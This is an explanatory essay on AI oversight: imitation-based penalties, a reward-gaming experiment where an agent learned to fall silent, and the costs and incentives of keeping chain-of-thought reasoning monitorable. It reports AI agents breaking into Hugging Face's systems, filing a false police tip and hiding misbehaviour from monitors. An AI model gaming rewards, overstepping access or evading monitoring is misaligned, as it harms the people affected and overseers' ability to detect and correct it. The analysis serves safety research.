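The imitation ceiling, which developers have now given up, limits harm only relative to what people do, and people do a good deal of harm. If programmers cheat on tests once in a hundred tasks and cheating always scores highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may cheat every time without breaking its limit. The method offers strong protection only against actions that are very rare in the data. Text from the internet includes fraud and malicious code, so its average author is a worse example to follow than a careful professional.

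Limiting each action also doesn't limit ability. Like the chess models that outplayed the people they copied, an imitator of many specialists could surpass any one of them by combining their knowledge. And if developers run an imitator a million times, even an action with a one-in-a-million chance per run has about a 63% chance of happening at least once.

A more technical doubt is whether D describes people at all. Developers can only measure the penalty against a model that has learned to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues show that a system can stay close to this imitator while behaving very differently from people. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful imitator can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to things people would never do, and more to simple behaviours than to complicated ones. A reinforcement learner can find one of these behaviours and make it more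 likely.

In the experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent that started as the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Because the transcript had a fixed length, it could fit more replies if they were empty, which earned more in total. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used most of the budget at the start. Once both had fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget.

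With a budget of 10, the agent managed this only part of the time but still used nearly all its budget on it. A behaviour that the agent always shows fits that budget only if the imitator assigns it a probability of at least about one in 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behaviour was less human-like than its budget suggests. Quantilisation has the same problem. If an imitator wrongly assigns some behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, quantilising with q = 0.01 can raise it to one in 220.

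More data helps surprisingly little in theory. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something unprecedented happens, the penalty for switching to a policy that earns almost the maximum reward depends mainly on how short a description of the reward and the event can be. As the data grow, the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complicated, but extremely slowly. The proof concerns an idealised learner that no one could build, and the experiment confirms only part of the argument, because silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it earns reward.

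Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which considers every plausible account of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of those accounts is correct, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to people. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help. They don't know a practical way to approximate such an imitator. They also concede that any penalty strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a superhuman system.

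## What does readable reasoning cost, and will developers pay for it?

Requiring a model to keep its reasoning readable can limit its performance, as a strict penalty can. The monitorability tax is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra computing it uses, to keep a model monitorable. Whether developers will accept this tax depends on its size and on how much of the benefit they keep.

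### Paying in computing or in ability

OpenAI measured the monitorability tax by comparing large models that reasoned briefly with smaller models that reasoned for longer. The smaller models were easier to monitor but used more computing. The researchers plotted each model's average pass rate on science, mathematics and programming tests against its monitorability score, g-mean², at many levels of reasoning effort. They could then see which model reached a given level of ability with the most monitorable reasoning.

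A rough rule for the computing a model uses to write its text is

C ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens written, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the large model has 100 billion parameters and the small one 20 billion. With invented figures for the results, a developer might face these options:

| Option | Tokens written | Relative computing | Tasks solved | g-mean² |
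|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 1 | 70% | 0.55 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 2,000 | 2 | 74% | 0.60 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 10,000 | 2 | 70% | 0.75 |

The small model needs twice the computing to match the large model's performance with brief reasoning. A developer could instead use that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer and solve 74% of the tasks. Compared with that option, the small model solves four percentage points fewer but scores 0.15 higher on monitorability. OpenAI uses "tax" for both the extra computing and the lost ability, and describes the loss of ability as small.

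OpenAI left waiting time out of the comparison. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 150, the three options take 20, 40 and 67 seconds. Someone waiting for an answer may mind the extra delay more than the computing cost, but it hardly matters for a job that runs overnight.

This exchange also requires a smaller model that can do the work. When only a developer's largest model can solve a task, and that model is already reasoning at full effort, the developer can't make the exchange without leaving the task undone. Such tasks probably include many of the ones where monitoring matters most.

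Asking follow-up questions is a much cheaper way to get some monitorability. OpenAI points out that these questions use extra compute only when someone wants a closer look. If a follow-up costs as much as the original run and the developer follows up on 1% of runs, the total cost rises by 1%.

Another measure of the price comes from the model that Anwar and colleagues trained for brevity and then repaired with their mutual-information reward, which made its reasoning longer again. After 200 steps of brevity training, the exchange was:

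| Test | Token savings given up | Lost monitorability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 19.8% | 56.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 17.8% | 42.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27.5% | 23.6% |

The trade-off between monitorability and length was favourable on science questions. On competition mathematics, the repair did no better than partly undoing the brevity training would, assuming monitorability returns in proportion to length. The difference may be because the repair training used only science questions. Developers therefore can't assume that a favourable trade-off on one kind of task will hold on another.

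### Designs and methods forgone

Other drawbacks are harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods give similar insight into a model. A developer that follows this advice rejects designs that might be more efficient and never finds out how well they would have worked at full scale.

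A developer that keeps all training pressure off the chain of thought also gives up step supervision of that text, even where it might make the model behave better. Users lose access to the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show it to users, who could report problems. They made no recommendation either way, because legal and reputational worries might push developers to train the text to look safe. The Forum declined to recommend publication for a similar reason.

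The biggest sacrifice for readable reasoning may be further gains in capability. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle linked better pretraining to growth in unwritten reasoning. If no training method can offset that growth, a developer that insisted on a fixed level of monitorability would eventually have to stop making its models more capable.

### Why one developer pays and others benefit

Readable reasoning helps a developer find faults in its training tasks and catch misbehaviour before customers do, but it also benefits people outside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 essay, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate, as saying that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. What the investigators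 learned is useful to every company that runs agents, and to governments and the public.

Suppose that readable reasoning costs each of two rival developers 10 units. It brings the developer that pays for it a benefit of 6 and brings its rival another 6, because a serious accident at one company would hurt both. One developer's results would then be:

| | Rival's reasoning is readable | Rival's reasoning is not |
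|---|---|---|
| Pays for readable reasoning | 2 | −4 |
| Doesn't pay | 6 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, the developer is 4 units better off if it doesn't keep its model's reasoning readable. Yet each gets 2 units if both keep it readable and nothing if neither does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out everyone else who would benefit. *Astra is hard to monitor* similarly concludes that companies will by default sacrifice too much readable reasoning, because it is both a private and a public good.

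A larger private benefit would solve the problem. If the developer's own benefit were 11 instead of 6, keeping reasoning readable would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects something like this, because a slightly misaligned model can do more harm as its abilities grow, so responsible developers will soon be unable to proceed without good monitoring. The essay extends the argument to irresponsible developers, on the grounds that few people would use an unreliable system that nobody can monitor. That is less convincing, because a model that hides its misbehaviour may look reliable to customers for a long time.

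Developers also face this choice with each new model, so a company may keep its models' reasoning readable as long as it believes its rivals are doing the same. A false rumour that a rival has stopped can then do as much damage as a rival actually stopping. When The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, Jakub Pachocki warned that confused reporting might start a "race into unmonitorability". Fortune (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

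Outsiders had no reliable way to settle the dispute. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared it to people arguing online about a public company's finances when they could have read its audited accounts. Ball wants independent experts to examine developers' architecture choices and report their findings to the government and the public.

### What researchers have asked for and developers have promised

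In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the safety reports that accompany new models, and use the scores when deciding what to train and release. The last request is the expensive one. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version of the model and write off the training it had paid for since. Korbak later said that most policy measures in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but that measuring monitorability and using the scores seem to have no significant downside.

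The Frontier Model Forum's brief of January 2026 gives similar advice and adds two norms, one on architecture and one against training the reasoning to "look nice". Both begin with "all else equal", which weakens them a lot, because developers are tempted to break them when all else is not equal. The brief's example is also an easy one, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much harder to read. The Forum doesn't say what a developer should do about a large gain that makes the reasoning slightly harder to read, though accepting a series of such gains could make it just as hard to read.

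So far, developers have done more to measure monitorability than to give up performance for it. OpenAI reported a steep decline in Astra's monitorability but still released the model. It argued that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against harm, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI does seem to have given up some performance by limiting the depth of computation, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

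Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised, for future models, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not define the limit. The full sentence, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, makes an exception if OpenAI finds "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The exception is reasonable because better evidence of good behaviour would make monitoring less necessary, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the evidence was good enough.

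For outsiders to check a limit, it would need a named test, a threshold and a consequence. For example, a company could promise not to release a model if a monitor that sees both its reasoning and actions catches fewer than 90% of sabotage attempts when set to flag at most 1% of honest runs. Korbak said after the release that OpenAI believes a certain level of monitorability is necessary and would soon explain its thinking.

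Several researchers asked for a joint commitment instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard, and stressed that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Korbak hoped the leading companies would agree never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model. Jasmine Wang, who had signed the 2025 paper, called for companies to commit to avoiding "neuralese", a popular name for reasoning in internal vectors instead of words.

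A ban on one design would be fairly easy to check, but it would not address the other causes of declining monitorability. If OpenAI is right that most of the decline came from models becoming more intelligent, companies could all keep such a promise while their models became steadily harder to monitor. Carroll's suggestion of shared bounds on monitorability itself would cover every cause, but companies would have to agree on how to measure monitorability, and a developer could train its models to do well on the agreed tests.

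*Astra is hard to monitor* adds that, for legal reasons, companies might have to make parallel commitments instead of an agreement. The obstacle is probably competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki goes beyond voluntary promises and calls for widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed possible concrete standards with outside organisations, but that nobody knows who is in charge of making sure safety keeps up.

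### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in turning these requests into obligations. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer that signs the code must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises such models, before putting a model on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists what the report should document, including the developer's risk analysis, its efforts to reduce the risks, outside evaluations and any material changes in the risks. The developer must also update the report as risks change.

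A sharp drop in how well people can read a leading model's reasoning would seem to be such a change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, says the code turns the 2025 request for monitorability reports into a filing with the AI Office.

But the code does not require developers to keep reasoning readable. ALLAI lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one of several suitable safety measures, alongside filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. A developer could report that its new model is harder to monitor, explain what other protections it has, and release it. Readability is decisive only if the remaining risk is unacceptable without it. The developer then has to take corrective action.

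The reports may help more with the incentive problem than this suggests. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can check a rumour about one of them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognises that developers and others may cooperate by agreeing to share information about serious risks, which could give companies some legal footing for comparing results.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI should be monitorable because unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They say greater capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. They open with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that an Anthropic agent submitted to a police department.

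Such cases show why a readable chain of thought matters after an incident as well as before it. Legal responsibility often depends on whether someone acted deliberately and what others could have foreseen. Server logs can show that an agent entered a system, but its chain of thought may be the best evidence of whether it was trying to get in or misunderstood an instruction, and of what its developer would have noticed by reading its reasoning as it worked.

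Legal scrutiny could also discourage developers from keeping this evidence. Readable reasoning adds to a company's legal risk if its own records can prove that its agent planned a break-in. Korbak and colleagues feared that this pressure, among others, would lead developers to make the text look safe. A liability rule would give developers a reason to accept the monitorability tax only if unreadable reasoning were at least as damaging in court as a readable plan.

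### The case against unconditional protection

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects to treating human-readable reasoning as a principle. In a comment quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Achiam praises past efforts to protect it but says that strategies that depend on it are certain to fail eventually, and that it is unwise to coordinate everyone around such a brittle technique. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the chance of readable reasoning breaking later is no reason to break it now, while it is useful and has no long-term replacement.

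Achiam makes a strong case against relying on the chain of thought alone, but a much weaker one for giving it up. The case for giving it up would be stronger if another method could soon replace it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that monitors based on a model's internal workings would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubted this, and pointed out that such monitors could also do better because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value, which would not be good news.

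Korbak and colleagues raise a more specific objection in the paper that did most to promote monitoring. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision could make models much better behaved by acting on their reasoning. A firm promise not to supervise the chain of thought would rule out such methods. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and the Frontier Model Forum makes the same allowance.

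*Monitorability Is Trainable* strengthens this objection, because its repair method works by training the chain of thought. A developer under an absolute ban on such training couldn't use it, even to undo damage from a length penalty. The training might also teach a model to control what its reasoning reveals, but Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in controllability on science questions after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. They propose keeping the current practice of protecting the chain of thought from direct pressure and adding a separate stage of training for monitorability.

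Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much misbehaviour goes undetected. If a model misbehaves at rate m and the monitor catches a share c, the undetected rate is

m × (1 − c)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these cases, so 2 go undetected. The developer then trains the model on its reasoning steps. Misbehaviour halves to 10 cases, but the monitor now catches only 70% of them, so 3 go undetected. At that catch rate, misbehaviour would have to fall by more than two thirds to reduce the number of undetected cases. If the catch rate had dropped only to 85%, a fall of more than a third would have been enough.

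But the developer would see the number of cases the monitor catches fall from 18 before the training to 7 afterwards, which looks like an improvement of about 60%. To judge whether the trade was a good one, the developer needs a way to count misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the reasoning it has just trained. Hidden tests can do this for cheating on coding tasks, but there is no comparable test for a model's goals.
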